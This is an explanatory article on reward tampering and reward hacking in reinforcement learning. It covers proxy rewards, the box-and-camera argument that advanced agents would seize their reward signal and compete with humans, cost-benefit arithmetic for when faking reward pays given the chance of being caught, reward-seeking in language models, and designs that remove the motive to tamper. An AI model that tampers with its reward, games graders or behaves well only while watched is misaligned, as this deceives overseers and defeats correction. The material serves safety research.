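# Reward tampering and proxy rewards that cannot tell the goal from an imitation

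## How a reward signal can come apart from the task

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Designers define the reward as a number that stands in for something they want, such as a won game or a clean floor. Training then pushes the agent towards whatever makes that number high, which is usually winning the game or cleaning the floor. But the agent may find another way to earn a high reward, or it may be able to interfere with the process that produces the reward, for example by covering a sensor, altering the scoring program or misleading the person who rates it. Researchers call this interference reward tampering.

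### An agent in a small world

The standard model of such an agent is the Markov decision process. Time runs in steps. At each step the world is in some state, the agent takes an action, and a transition function gives the probability of each possible next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so that nothing earlier matters. A reward function attaches a number to each state. The agent's policy is its rule for acting: for every state, a probability for each action. The value of a policy π over an episode of m steps is the expected sum of the rewards,

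J(π) = E[R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₘ],

and a reward-maximising agent looks for the policy with the highest J. Many versions also shrink later rewards by a discount factor, which changes little in what follows.

A small grid from Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, makes this concrete. The grid holds an agent, one diamond, three rocks and a goal area. The agent pushes an object by walking into it from a neighbouring square. The designers want diamonds in the goal area and no rocks, so the reward at step t is

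Rₜ = (diamonds in the goal area) − (rocks in the goal area).

A state is the position of everything on the grid. Reward arrives at every step, so an agent collects more by getting the diamond in sooner. In an episode of 20 steps, an agent that gets it in at step 8 and then leaves the objects where they are collects 13 points, while one that takes until step 15 collects 6. Pushing a rock in beside the diamond brings the reward per step back to zero.

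The formula above takes as input the true positions of the objects, which nobody has outside toy problems. In a partially observed Markov decision process, the agent and the reward function each receive only an observation of the state, O(S), such as a camera image or a GPS reading. They may share one sensor or have one each. A single observation often doesn't determine the state, so a good policy may need the whole history of observations and actions, and a reward function may use that history too.

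### Two rewards instead of one

The textbook model assumes that designers can give each state a reward such that collecting the most reward amounts to doing the task. Everitt and colleagues drop this assumption and distinguish two quantities. The intended reward is the score an outcome would get if the designers' actual aim were measured perfectly. The observed reward is the number the agent receives, and it is the only one used in training.

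The gap between the reward and the task is worse than random noise because it doesn't average out over many readings. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and yields the maximum score. Every visit to the shower gives the same wrong number, so more experience only makes the robot more confident in it. For this reason, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls for logging real task metrics separately from the training reward. Experimenters who study tampering do this by recording a performance score, which measures the intended task and which the agent never receives.

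Even when every sensor works, designers usually have to use a proxy reward, a measurable signal that stands in for the intended one. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues show how easily a harmless-looking proxy can go wrong. A robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room at one point. Suppose the proxy rewards only the attic. Cleaning the attic then scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner values those outcomes at 1 and 2. A proxy that gives one point each for the attic and the bedroom avoids this error here, since it never ranks one clean room above two.

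"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" calls two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. It proves that, over the set of all policies, including those that act partly at random, any two reward functions are hackable unless one rates every policy the same or both rank all policies identically. The standard is strict, since one such pair of policies is enough to make the functions hackable. The result shows that some change in policy would raise the proxy reward and lower the true reward, but it doesn't show whether training will ever lead to such a change.

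### Along the reward process

The reward process is everything that produces the observed reward, and each part of it can fail in its own way. If a program counts the diamonds and rocks in the image from a camera above the grid's goal area, the process has a sensor (the camera), a reward function (the program) and a channel that carries the result to the learning algorithm. Often it also includes people, whose feedback trains or corrects the reward function.

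A reward signal can stop matching the task when a sensor gives a misleading picture of the world. Everitt and colleagues give the hypothetical case of a self-driving car whose GPS receiver has a bug that makes the car appear to be at its destination. Once the car finds the bug, it stops driving. Skalse and colleagues describe a real case in which a robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead placed itself between the object and the camera, which tricked the reward model.

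The reward function can be wrong as written. The first example in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, by Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, is a boat-racing game in which the score rewarded hitting targets. The agent earned a high score by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, and it lost every race. The other danger is that the agent changes the reward function, which is typically a program on a nearby computer. Some versions of Super Mario have a bug that runs arbitrary code when a player makes the right sequence of moves in the game. The paper described an agent using this bug to redefine the score as possible in principle.

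When designers cannot write down a reward function, they can train one on people's judgements instead. People make mistakes, and an agent may also deceive or influence them. Everitt and colleagues (2021) mention the hypothesis that social media recommendation algorithms shift their users' emotional state to get more "likes". If this is true and the intended task is to serve useful content, those algorithms already tamper with their own reward process.

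Finally, the reward can change in the channel that carries it to the agent. Even if the reward function outputs the correct number, the agent can receive a different one because a memory error has overwritten the original or because the agent has taken over the register that stores it.

### Gaming, tampering and a picture of a diamond

Reward hacking means getting high observed reward without doing the intended task. Its types differ in what the agent does to the reward process.

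Reward gaming leaves the process intact and exploits a flaw in the reward function. Suppose the programmers of the grid had paid one point each time a diamond enters the goal area, instead of one point for every step it stays there. Like the boat in the lagoon, the agent could then keep earning points by repeatedly pushing its single diamond in and then out again from the other side until the episode ended.

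An agent can tamper with its reward function only if it can reach something in the world that sets the rewards. If the grid had a square that switched the value of a rock from −1 to +1, the agent could step on it and then fill the goal area with rocks, which are more plentiful than diamonds.

In input tampering, the reward function is unchanged but receives false information. For example, the agent holds a photograph of a diamond in front of the camera, and the program counts it as a diamond.

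Some proxies are worse than others because they take the same value for the outcome the designers want and for an imitation of it. The diamond count is one of these indistinguishable proxy signals. Let s be a state with a real diamond in the goal area, and s′ a state with no diamond there but a good photograph of one in front of the lens. The camera produces the same image in both, so O(s) = O(s′), and therefore R(O(s)) = R(O(s′)) for every function R that takes the image as its input. The intended rewards, however, are 1 for s and 0 for s′. A forum post, *clarifying wireheading terminology*, makes the general point in a footnote that the reward cannot distinguish two states of the world that yield the same observation. Rewriting the counting program therefore does not help. The designers have to bring in further information, perhaps from a scale under the goal area or a record of the agent's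 movements.

Whether the imitation earns more reward then depends on how long each option takes. If the agent can have the photograph up by step 2 but the diamond in place only by step 8, the photograph earns 19 points in a 20-step episode and the diamond earns 13. The performance score would be 0 for the photograph and 13 for the diamond. An agent that has already delivered the diamond can still gain from adding a photograph if the program counts both.

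Saying that the agent has "tampered" with the camera here is not straightforward, because the camera works perfectly and shows whatever is in front of it. Everitt and colleagues therefore define input tampering by the relation between the reading and the features of the world that matter for the task. Some change in that relation is normal, as when a robot turns its head. Tampering begins when the agent pushes the relation outside the range its designers intended, so whether a change counts as tampering depends on their intentions.

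### Where usage differs

The terms above follow the post by Everitt and colleagues, which classes both gaming and tampering as reward hacking. Skalse and colleagues also treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking, but they find the line between tampering and gaming "somewhat imprecise". If the state includes the effects of tampering, a reward function could in principle penalise it, so failing to do so is just another flaw in the reward function. This objection is sound for a reward function that takes the full state as input, but it is weaker for one that takes only a camera image, because the photograph leaves no trace in the image to penalise.

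The 2021 paper instead contrasts tampering with reward hacking, because work on hacking considers unintended reward from any cause. It also excludes gaming from tampering, but later calls input tampering "a specific variety of gaming", since the agent has fooled a reward function that still runs as written. Recent papers also use the terms differently. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) equates reward hacking with "specification gaming" and divides it into flawed reward signals and exploitable environments, with a boundary it describes as "necessarily fuzzy". *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) lists reward tampering and wireheading as two of six categories of reward hacking.

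"Wireheading" is the older word for tampering and the least precise. It goes back to experiments in which rats worked to receive an electric current to their own brains, which Olds and Milner reported in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (1954). Thompson's *James Olds* (1999) reprints Olds's account of one animal that had gone 24 hours without food but still stopped at the point in the maze where it received the current and never went on to eat.

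AI researchers have extended the term "wireheading" in several ways. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of idealised agents, applies it to an agent that takes control of its reward signal, its sensors or both. Yampolskiy, in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, classes faked sensory input as "indirect wireheading" and includes counterfeit money among the human examples. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, likewise treats a device that fakes an agent's input as the exact counterpart of the rat's lever. By contrast, *clarifying wireheading terminology* reserves the term for direct interference with the signal on its way into the learning algorithm.

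The distinction matters because the remedies differ. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) argues that a badly specified reward calls for a better specification, whereas wireheading calls for systems in which the agent does not control its reward signal and cannot gain control of it. The boat's problem calls for a new scoring rule, but changing the rule won't stop an agent that can overwrite its stored score.

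### Three questions for the evidence

Whether tampering would increase an agent's observed reward depends on the environment and the reward process, so one can often find out without training anything. Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an instrumental goal to bring about an event if it can cause the event and the event raises its observed reward. In an extreme case from *AIXIjs*, a square in a grid lets the agent replace every later reward with the largest whole number JavaScript can safely handle, about 10¹⁶, which is far more than any policy could get in that grid without tampering.

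An agent that has never stepped on the square can discover what it does only by stepping on it by chance or by working out its effect. Everitt and colleagues note that instrumental goals matter mainly for systems capable enough to act on them. In 2021 they judged that most agents weren't capable of serious tampering, but such judgements soon go out of date. Skalse and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning often settles on mediocre policies and that better optimisation can change behaviour abruptly. They cite experiments in which proxy and true reward rose together for a while, then the true reward collapsed while the proxy kept rising. A weak agent's good behaviour is therefore poor evidence of how a stronger one will behave.

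An agent's behavior may not reveal whether it seeks reward itself. Suppose two agents train in a grid with no photographs, and one comes to pursue diamonds in the goal area while the other comes to pursue a high reward. They behave identically until a photograph appears in the grid. Even an agent that holds up photographs may not be seeking reward, because it may have picked up a habit that training happened to reinforce. *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that reward shapes an agent's habits of thought during training, and that deep reinforcement learning agents will not come to value the reward signal itself above all else.

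One way to test whether a model is seeking reward is to change what it believes about its grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) proposes that a reward-seeker's behaviour should follow such a change. Changing a single belief is not enough, because a model that learns the grader prefers one style of code and then writes in that style may be trying to please the grader, or may have inferred that the user likes the style too. The method therefore makes the grader's supposed preference conflict with the user's.

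*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* argues that a very capable agent that has to infer from its rewards what its designers want may decide that they want the reward itself to be sent. No observation can refute that belief.

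## Theory: why reward data cannot tell the goal from its imitation

The claim that no observation can refute such a belief rests on a thought experiment about a box and a camera. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne developed the experiment in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, and Cohen and Hutter retold it for general readers in The Conversation.

### The box and the camera

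Suppose a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that always correctly measures how good the world is. A camera points at the box, a program reads the digits in the image, and a reinforcement learning agent receives the result as its reward. As Cohen explains in Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, the box removes the problem that any real report of how good the world is might be flawed. The designers only have to get the number to the agent.

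The agent starts without a model of the world, so it has to learn from experience how its actions affect its reward. Two hypotheses fit its entire record, however long. Under the box hypothesis, the reward equals the number on the box, while under the camera hypothesis it equals the number the camera sees. The two numbers have always been the same, so the record gives no reason to prefer either hypothesis, and more data of the same kind wouldn't help.

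The hypotheses predict different rewards if the camera sees a different number from the one on the box. The agent can arrange this by writing a 1 on a piece of paper and holding it in front of the lens. The reward is 1, because the program reads the camera's image. The reward has now matched the camera and not the box, so the agent drops the box hypothesis and from then on works to control what the camera sees, which is input tampering.

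The test must have this result, even if the designers add safeguards. Suppose they post a guard who enters a reward of 0 whenever she sees the paper. The agent learns that using the paper brings no reward while she is watching. But her zeros also reach the agent through some physical channel, so they fit the hypothesis that reward is whatever number arrives in memory as well as the camera readings do. The designers can stop one trick after another from bringing reward, but they can't send a reward that contradicts this hypothesis, because any reward they send is a number that arrives in memory. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* calls this a "fundamental ambiguity in the data about its goal".

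Interviewers asked Cohen why nobody just tells the agent to make the world better. Cohen answered that there is no clear way to turn that instruction into a program that chooses actions to carry it out. That answer is now dated, because language-model agents routinely act on written instructions. But their developers also train them with rewards, and whatever delivers those rewards has the same role as the camera.

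### When a test is worth its price

Whether the agent holds up the paper depends on the reward it expects. Suppose honest work yields a reward of 0.6 per step. Faking yields 1 per step if the camera hypothesis is right and 0 if the box hypothesis is right. The agent gives the camera hypothesis a probability of 0.1.

If the agent had to commit to faking without a test, it would expect 0.1 a step and would do better to keep working. A test lets it risk a single step instead. If the test fails, it goes back to work, having lost 0.6. If the test succeeds, it earns an extra 0.4 on every step that remains. With N steps remaining, the expected gain is

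0.1 × 0.4 × N = 0.04N,

which exceeds the price of 0.6 once N is greater than 15. More generally, if honest work pays h, faking pays f and the camera hypothesis has probability p, the test pays when

N > h / (p × (f − h)).

A sceptical agent therefore needs a longer future, but not an impossibly long one. If p is one in a million, the threshold is 1.5 million steps, which an agent taking ten steps a second completes in under two days. The threshold also rises with the success rate of honest work. If that rate is 0.9 a step instead of 0.6, and p is again 0.1, the agent needs 90 steps. Discounting makes later steps count for less, so in the original example the test is not worthwhile if each step is worth less than 15/16 of the one before.

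The risk of testing matters much more. Suppose that, with probability q, someone notices the paper and switches the agent off, so that it earns nothing afterwards. An agent that tests and gets away with it can expect 0.64 a step (1 with probability 0.1, and 0.6 otherwise), against 0.6 for one that never tests. Even with an endless future, the test is worthwhile only if (1 − q) × 0.64 is more than 0.6, so q must be below one in sixteen. Good supervision can therefore deter an agent that cares only about reward, as long as the agent believes its chance of being caught is at least that high.

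### The assumptions

The full argument, which ends in catastrophe and not just in a covered camera, rests on six assumptions.

1. The agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person would, and these include hypotheses about where its rewards come from.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning something new, and acts rationally on that understanding.
3. It has no strong built-in bias towards the box hypothesis over the camera hypothesis.
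4. The test costs little, whichever hypothesis is right.
5. An agent with enough freedom to act can gain the power to secure its reward for good.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent would beat humans in a direct contest.

The argument that the agent would tamper with its reward needs only the first four assumptions. The other two extend it to human survival. In The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter argue that the agent would never stop trying to raise the probability that the camera sees a 1 forever. More energy can always lower the risk that an asteroid, a cosmic ray or a meddling human damages the camera, so they conclude that the agent would compete with people for all the energy on Earth. A reader can accept that the agent would put a piece of paper in front of the lens and still doubt that it would go this far to protect the camera.

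The strongest assumption is the one about hypotheses. Besides intelligence, it assumes an agent that deliberately works out where reward comes from, and the rest of the argument has that agent choose its actions by the answer. Most of the later dispute is about this step. The assumption about bias is weaker than it looks. Every learning system favours some explanations over others, but the arithmetic shows that a modest bias only delays the test. The assumption that the test is easy to run is plausible for an agent that can reach its own sensors or scoring code, but hard to accept for one that plays chess on an isolated machine.

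### What each way out gives up

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* discusses five approaches that might avoid the problem. Each blocks a different step of the argument, but the paper raises concerns about all of them.

An imitation learner copies what people do. It doesn't plan to raise a reward, so the argument doesn't apply to it, and it won't hold paper up to a camera unless its demonstrators do. But choosing imitation means giving up the reason for using reinforcement learning. In the interview with Hear This Idea, Cohen describes reinforcement learning as the method for reaching a long-term goal when you don't just want to imitate a person doing it.

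Suppose a risk-averse agent judges every plan by the worst outcome among the hypotheses it finds plausible. Honest work yields a reward of 0.6 a step under both hypotheses, while a test loses 0.6 if the box hypothesis is right, so this agent never tests, however long its future. But the same caution rules out many harmless experiments that the agent needs to learn its job. Such an agent is also hard to build. Cohen told interviewers he was stuck on making pessimistic reinforcement learning run efficiently.

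The paper's result also covers inverse reinforcement learning, in which the agent has no reward signal to fake and instead infers what people want from what they do. The result applies to any observations that inform an agent about its goal, and the agent still observes human behaviour through cameras and logs. It can therefore mistake the record of a person's choice for the choice itself.

A myopic agent counts only the next reward or the next few. It violates the assumption that testing loses little reward, because it has no long future in which to make up the loss. It also can't carry out long plans, which rules out much of the work people would want from it. Myopia removes only the motive to give up reward now to search for a trick. An agent that already knows about the paper still gains 0.4 by holding it up on the next step.

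The remaining approach is quantilisation, in which the agent picks at random from its better options instead of taking the best one.

### Rewards as evidence

An agent could also respond to the paper by treating the 1 as a misreading and continuing to work for the number on the box. Such an agent uses the observed reward as evidence about the intended reward, and doesn't try to raise the observed reward for its own sake. In 2017, Everitt and colleagues asked how well such an agent would do.

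Their model, the corrupt reward Markov decision process, adds one part to the ordinary kind. A corruption function C takes the state and the intended reward in that state, and returns the observed reward:

observed reward in s = C_s(intended reward in s).

The corruption function C leaves the reward unchanged in states where the sensor works, but turns any intended reward into 1 when the house robot is in the shower. The agent doesn't know the transition function, the intended rewards or C. It knows only a class M of worlds that it might be in.

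Regret measures a policy's failure by how much less intended reward it collects, up to time t, than the best policy chosen with knowledge of the true world. The worst-case regret of a policy π starting in state s₀, written Reg(M, π, s₀, t), is its largest regret across all worlds in the class M.

The no-free-lunch theorem has two conditions. The possible rewards are evenly spaced values between 0 and 1, and the class contains every possible assignment of intended rewards to states together with every possible corruption function. Then for every policy π, every starting state s₀ and every time t,

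Reg(M, π, s₀, t) ≥ ½ × the largest value of Reg(M, π̌, s₀, t) for any policy π̌.

So no policy, however clever, can cut the worst possible regret by more than half.

A small example shows why. The robot can bake cakes, where its sensor reads 0.6, or stand in the shower, where it reads 1. In one possible world, the cakes are really worth 0.6 and the shower is worth 0. In another, the cakes are worth 0.4 and the shower is worth 1. Suitable corruption functions make the readings the same in both worlds. If the robot bakes, it loses nothing in the first world and 0.6 a step in the second. If it showers, the losses are reversed. If it splits its time evenly, it loses 0.3 a step in either world, and it can't guarantee a smaller loss.

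The general proof can use the same trick. Take any world μ and build its mirror image μ′, in which every intended reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption function changes so that all the readings stay the same. Both worlds belong to the class, because it excludes none. A policy receives the same information in both worlds, so it behaves the same way, and its intended rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 per step. Now let μ be the world where some policy suffers the largest possible regret, R. That policy is the worst in μ, but it is the best in μ′ because mirroring the rewards reverses the ranking of policies. Whatever policy the agent follows, its regrets in μ and μ′ add up to R, so at least one of them must be R/2 or more.

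Everitt and colleagues don't find this surprising. If the corruption can take any form, the observed reward has no connection with the intended one, and nobody could learn anything from it. They take the theorem as a reason to specify exactly how the two are related. In the examples of the shower and the boat in the lagoon, a corrupt state can show a high reward where the intended reward is zero, so the natural assumption that the difference is always small fails in both.

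They also try a different assumption, that some states are known to be safe and at most q of the others are corrupt. To make the problem easier, they let the agent get from any state to any other and stay wherever it likes, and they make good states plentiful. For example, at least half of the states outside the safe set have an intended reward above one half. Even so, for any q greater than 1, there are classes of worlds in which both an ordinary reward maximiser and the agent that treats rewards as evidence do almost as badly as possible. Over the long run, and given a mild condition on their beliefs, both lose 1 − 1/|S| per step, where |S| is the number of states. With ten states, that is 0.9 out of a possible 1.

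The second failure is more interesting because that agent has the right aim. It wants intended reward and knows that some readings are false, but has no evidence of which ones. It therefore settles on the reading it thinks best indicates a high intended reward, and a corrupt state can display that reading too. The theorem shows only that such classes exist, not how common they are in practice, but the weakness behind it is general. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns the reward of a state only by being in it, so the only evidence about the shower comes from the sensor in the shower. Decoupled feedback is meant to address this by letting the agent learn about a state from somewhere else.

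### Means that look like ends

Designers who don't trust a sensor can learn a reward function from people's choices instead, but choices can also fit two different goals. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, whose AI assistant sees her choose vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, in which case the assistant should cook them more often. Or she may dislike them and eat them only as a means to good health, in which case it should look for a healthier ice cream.

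A common method of learning from choices, which Christiano and colleagues described in 2017, can't separate these cases. People compare pairs of short stretches of behaviour, h and h′, and the method looks for a reward function r̂ that makes their choices likely. It assumes that

P(a person prefers h to h′) = σ(total reward in h − total reward in h′),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. But people also care about where a stretch of behaviour leads. Someone choosing between two cars thinks about how well each will age. Marklund and colleagues therefore use a model in which people add the value of the final state, meaning the reward they expect to follow from it. They prove that if people choose this way, and the method has unlimited data comparing single moves from the same state, then it recovers the value of each state plus a constant. This holds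 as long as the comparisons link all the states together. The learned function then pays the agent for being somewhere promising, whether or not anything good ever comes of it.

This can do harm, even though it rewards the agent for doing what a person would do along the way. The paper shows this with a world of three states. The intended reward is 0 in the common state, −1 per step in the means state, and a large M in the goal state. Each attempt to leave the common state succeeds with only a small probability ε and takes the agent to the means state. The agent can stay there as long as it likes or move on to the goal state, after which it returns to the common state.

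Suppose M is 100 and ε is 0.01. A full round takes about 102 steps and gives an intended reward of 99, or 0.97 a step. Suppose also that the proxy reward is correct everywhere except in the means state, where it is 5 instead of −1. On this proxy, a full round gives 105, or about 1.03 a step, but staying in the means state gives 5 a step, so the agent goes there and never leaves. Its intended reward is then −1 on every step, the worst average possible in this world, although the proxy's error was only about a twentieth of the reward for the goal. The paper proves that any fixed degree of confusion between reward and value leads to this outcome once M is large enough and ε is small enough.

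The theorem covers only this small world. Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble wherever an agent can't visit the most rewarding states often but can linger in promising ones, and they leave a general theorem to later work. They also say their exact definition of the confusion is probably too strict for real learned rewards.

This is reward gaming, and the ambiguity behind it is milder than the one with the camera. The assistant could offer Alice a healthy ice cream, and her choice would count against one of the two explanations. The agent in front of the box has no such test. But an assistant has to know which test to run, and the standard method of fitting rewards to choices doesn't include running it.

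### Whether agents aim at reward at all

The argument about the box concerns an agent that chooses its actions by the reward it predicts. Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that training need not produce such an agent, since reward may only instil habits. In *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, Betley (2026) repeats Turner's example of such a habit, in which a robot may learn a rule to grab trash with a particular motor routine when its trash detector fires near the centre of its view. Although reward produced this rule, the rule does not refer to reward, so a robot built from such rules has no use for a piece of paper with a 1 on it.

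The objection also applies to agents that understand their training. An agent that comes to care about diamonds before it learns where its rewards come from may discover the camera trick but see no point in using it, because it yields no diamonds. If the agent never tries the trick, training never reinforces that behavior. People who know roughly how a drug would make them feel often turn it down for a similar reason. Researchers dispute whether the order in which an agent learns these things matters this much in a large neural network.

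Cohen replies that the argument doesn't need an agent that values reward for its own sake. The assumption about hypotheses states what the agent will do, not just what it could do, and the environment it investigates includes the process that hands out rewards. Cohen concedes that the paper should have made this clearer. An agent that judges success by how much reward it observes, and then pursues success, will behave as the argument predicts, whatever its reason for doing so.

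The reply works for agents of that kind, but it doesn't show that training produces them. An agent can model the source of its reward in detail and use that knowledge for something else, just as a chess player can know how to cheat but want only honest wins. So Cohen and Turner mostly disagree about which kinds of agents training produces, and an argument about ideal reasoners can't settle that.

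*Physics of RL*, a forum post, presents a toy mathematical model of the question. Each attempt at a task either includes reasoning about how to get reward or is aimed directly at the task. Both kinds of attempt start with some skill at earning reward and improve with practice, and training makes the more successful kind more common. In a single environment, reward-seeking can win if it starts with an advantage and the direct approach doesn't improve too fast. It can also win from an equal start if it improves quickly enough.

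Adding environments favors reward-seeking, provided that what the model learns in one carries over to others. The habit of asking what the grader will check may help with every coding puzzle, while the trick to one puzzle helps only with that puzzle. With enough variety, reward-seeking takes over in the model even if it was very rare at the start. The rarer it was, the more variety this takes, and plotting the variety needed against the initial rarity on logarithmic axes gives nearly a straight line.

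The result depends on reward-seeking scoring better on average and generalising at least as well as direct skills do. Neither condition is certain. A reader of the post pointed out that arithmetic, which isn't reward-seeking, probably generalises well too. The post itself describes several of its assumptions as unrealistic, including that getting better at a task directly does nothing for the attempts that reason about reward. It also notes that a model could in principle earn full reward by memorising good actions for every training environment, without representing reward.

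Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops this kind of reasoning into a formal framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the team verified it across different training pipelines and models. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. Turner's objection should therefore hold for an agent trained on one narrow task, which can get by on habits, but a language model trained on thousands of different tasks, all with graders, is under much more pressure to think about graders.

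Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, writes that current models are "pretty convergently" reward-seeking, meaning that they actively reason about what would score well and act on it. This differs from reward hacking. The boat in the lagoon hacked its reward without any concept of reward. A model can also seek reward without hacking it, for example if it could rig its unit tests but holds back because a grader would probably notice. Reward-seeking isn't universal, though. When vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the test that changes a model's beliefs about its grader on the open model Olmo 3, the effect did not appear.

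Turner is right that training with rewards doesn't by itself make a model seek reward, and the Olmo result fits that. But the essay's stronger prediction, that deep reinforcement learning agents won't value reward above all else, is much less reassuring than it sounds. A model that infers what its grader will reward and acts accordingly may not strongly value reward, yet Cohen's argument still applies to it if the other assumptions hold.

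Training can also lead an agent to tamper with its reward without the agent planning an experiment. In the box argument, a single agent plans a test and uses its remaining steps to recover the reward it gave up to run it. In training, if one attempt in ten thousand happens to cover the camera, the high reward strengthens whatever led to it, even though no agent reasoned about hypotheses. This can happen whenever the camera is reachable and there are enough attempts, even if the agent is not rational and has few steps left.

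We should also expect a capable reward-seeker to behave well under close supervision. Meinke's cautious coder leaves the unit tests alone because it expects someone to check. In the example with the paper, an agent that puts the chance of a shutdown at one in ten will do honest work indefinitely. It will hold up the paper if it later concludes that the chance is one in a hundred and it has at least 19 steps left.

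## Theory: reward designs that remove the motive to change the reward function

The threat of a shutdown deters an agent only while it expects to be caught. Designers could also isolate the computer that runs the reward function, or encrypt the program, but Everitt and colleagues, who devised the grid of rocks and diamonds, expect a sufficiently capable agent to get round most defences. They look instead for objectives that give an agent nothing to gain by rewriting its reward function, even if it can. To check whether an objective has this property, they draw it as a causal influence diagram.

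### Reading motives from a diagram

A causal influence diagram is a graph with three types of node. A square is a decision by the agent, a diamond is a reward it tries to maximise, and a circle is any other variable, such as the positions of the objects on the grid. A solid arrow means that one node can affect another. A dotted arrow into a decision comes from something the agent knows when it decides. The arrows never form a loop.

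In the ordinary grid, the first action A₁ affects the next state S₂, which determines the reward R₂ and also affects the state after it:

A₁ → S₂ → R₂ and A₁ → S₂ → S₃ → R₃.

A dotted arrow from S₂ to the second action A₂ records that the agent sees the grid before it moves again.

Influencing X can be an instrumental goal only if the agent's action affects X and X affects its reward. In a causal diagram, this means that X must lie on a directed path from a decision to a reward. The agent on the grid has no instrumental reason to repaint the walls, because no reward depends on their colour. If its designers gave it extra reward on sunny days, it would still have no instrumental reason to try to change the weather, because its actions don't affect the weather.

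Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, prove this rule for diagrams with a single decision, which can be the choice of a whole policy. Their test imagines that a decision d affects X alone, while everything else stays as it is under the agent's optimal policy. Let U be the total reward, and U(X_d) the total reward when only X responds to d. The agent has an incentive to control X if, given what it knows,

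E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U]

under every optimal policy. Their example is a recommender system that earns reward for clicks. The posts it chooses affect the user's opinions, and the opinions affect the clicks, so changing the user's opinions may pay. The designers can cut this path by rewarding the system for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original opinions. The system still has a reason to choose posts the user would like. But the cut holds only if the model really predicts the original user's clicks and hasn't absorbed the effect of earlier posts.

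A diagram can rule out an instrumental goal but can't prove that one exists, because an arrow from X to Y means that Y can depend on X, not that it always does. For example, if a reward function already gives the maximum reward in every state, the agent can't gain by altering it, even though the diagram has a path from the agent's action through the reward function to the reward. The diagram also doesn't measure how strong a motive is, and if the designers overlook a real causal link, they may wrongly rule out a motive.

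An agent can still affect something it has no motive to change. For example, it can knock over a vase on its way to the goal without gaining anything from the broken vase. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proves that the same graphical criterion applies to intention as to the incentive to control, so a missing path does rule out the agent causing the effect on purpose.

Another rule covers nodes that affect reward only through the agent's later actions. The agent's only reason to influence such a node is to learn more from it. For example, a robot that wipes its camera lens gets no reward for the clean lens itself, but the clearer view helps it choose its next move.

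### A reward function within reach

To model tampering, Everitt and colleagues let the reward function itself vary. Write θₜ for its settings at step t and θ* for the settings the designers intend. Then

observed reward at step t = R(Sₜ; θₜ),
intended reward at step t = R(Sₜ; θ*).

The settings at the next step depend on the present settings, the intended ones, the state and the agent's action, so the model covers both a user's corrections and the agent's interference. It adds a path to the diagram. Beside the legitimate path A₁ → S₂ → R₂ there is now

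A₁ → θ₂ → R₂,

along which the agent earns reward by changing what counts as reward. The user benefits from the state of the world and rarely from the settings, so the designers want the agent to use only the first path.

The arrows alone don't show which changes are tampering, because a user's correction also changes the settings. Designers count on certain conditions to make the settings right, such as the agent leaving the code alone and not dodging its user. Reward function tampering means influencing the reward function by breaking those conditions. Preventing a correction therefore counts as tampering, even if the agent never touches the code.

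In the version of the grid built for this problem, the reward is

Rₜ = θ(diamond) × (diamonds in the goal area) + θ(rock) × (rocks in the goal area).

Two tiles hold the settings, and the agent flips a setting between −1 and +1 by standing on its tile. The designers want diamonds, but the settings start at −1 for diamonds and +1 for rocks. A user occupies a separate tile on the agent's direct path to the objects. If the agent walks over that tile, the user resets diamonds to +1 and rocks to −1, but the agent can also walk around it.

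In a simplified example, the agent can push one diamond and two rocks into the goal area. A standard agent changes the diamond setting so that every object gives +1, then pushes in all three. Once it has finished, it observes a reward of 3 per step, while the intended reward is 1 − 2 = −1.

### Judging plans by the current reward function

The first remedy changes one subscript. At step k, a standard agent chooses the policy with the highest expected value of

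R(Sₖ₊₁; θₖ₊₁) + R(Sₖ₊₂; θₖ₊₂) + … + R(Sₘ; θₘ),

in which the settings of each later step judge the state at that step. A current-reward-function agent maximises

R(Sₖ₊₁; θₖ) + R(Sₖ₊₂; θₖ) + … + R(Sₘ; θₖ)

instead. It simulates where each policy would lead and scores every simulated state by the settings in force now. It might well prefer easier settings, but θₖ is already fixed when it acts, so no arrow runs from its action to the settings that do the judging.

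The idea predates the diagrams. Schmidhuber used it for a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, and Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) includes a proposition that such an agent won't choose to modify its utility function, the function it uses to value outcomes. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) calls the idea "an elegant solution".

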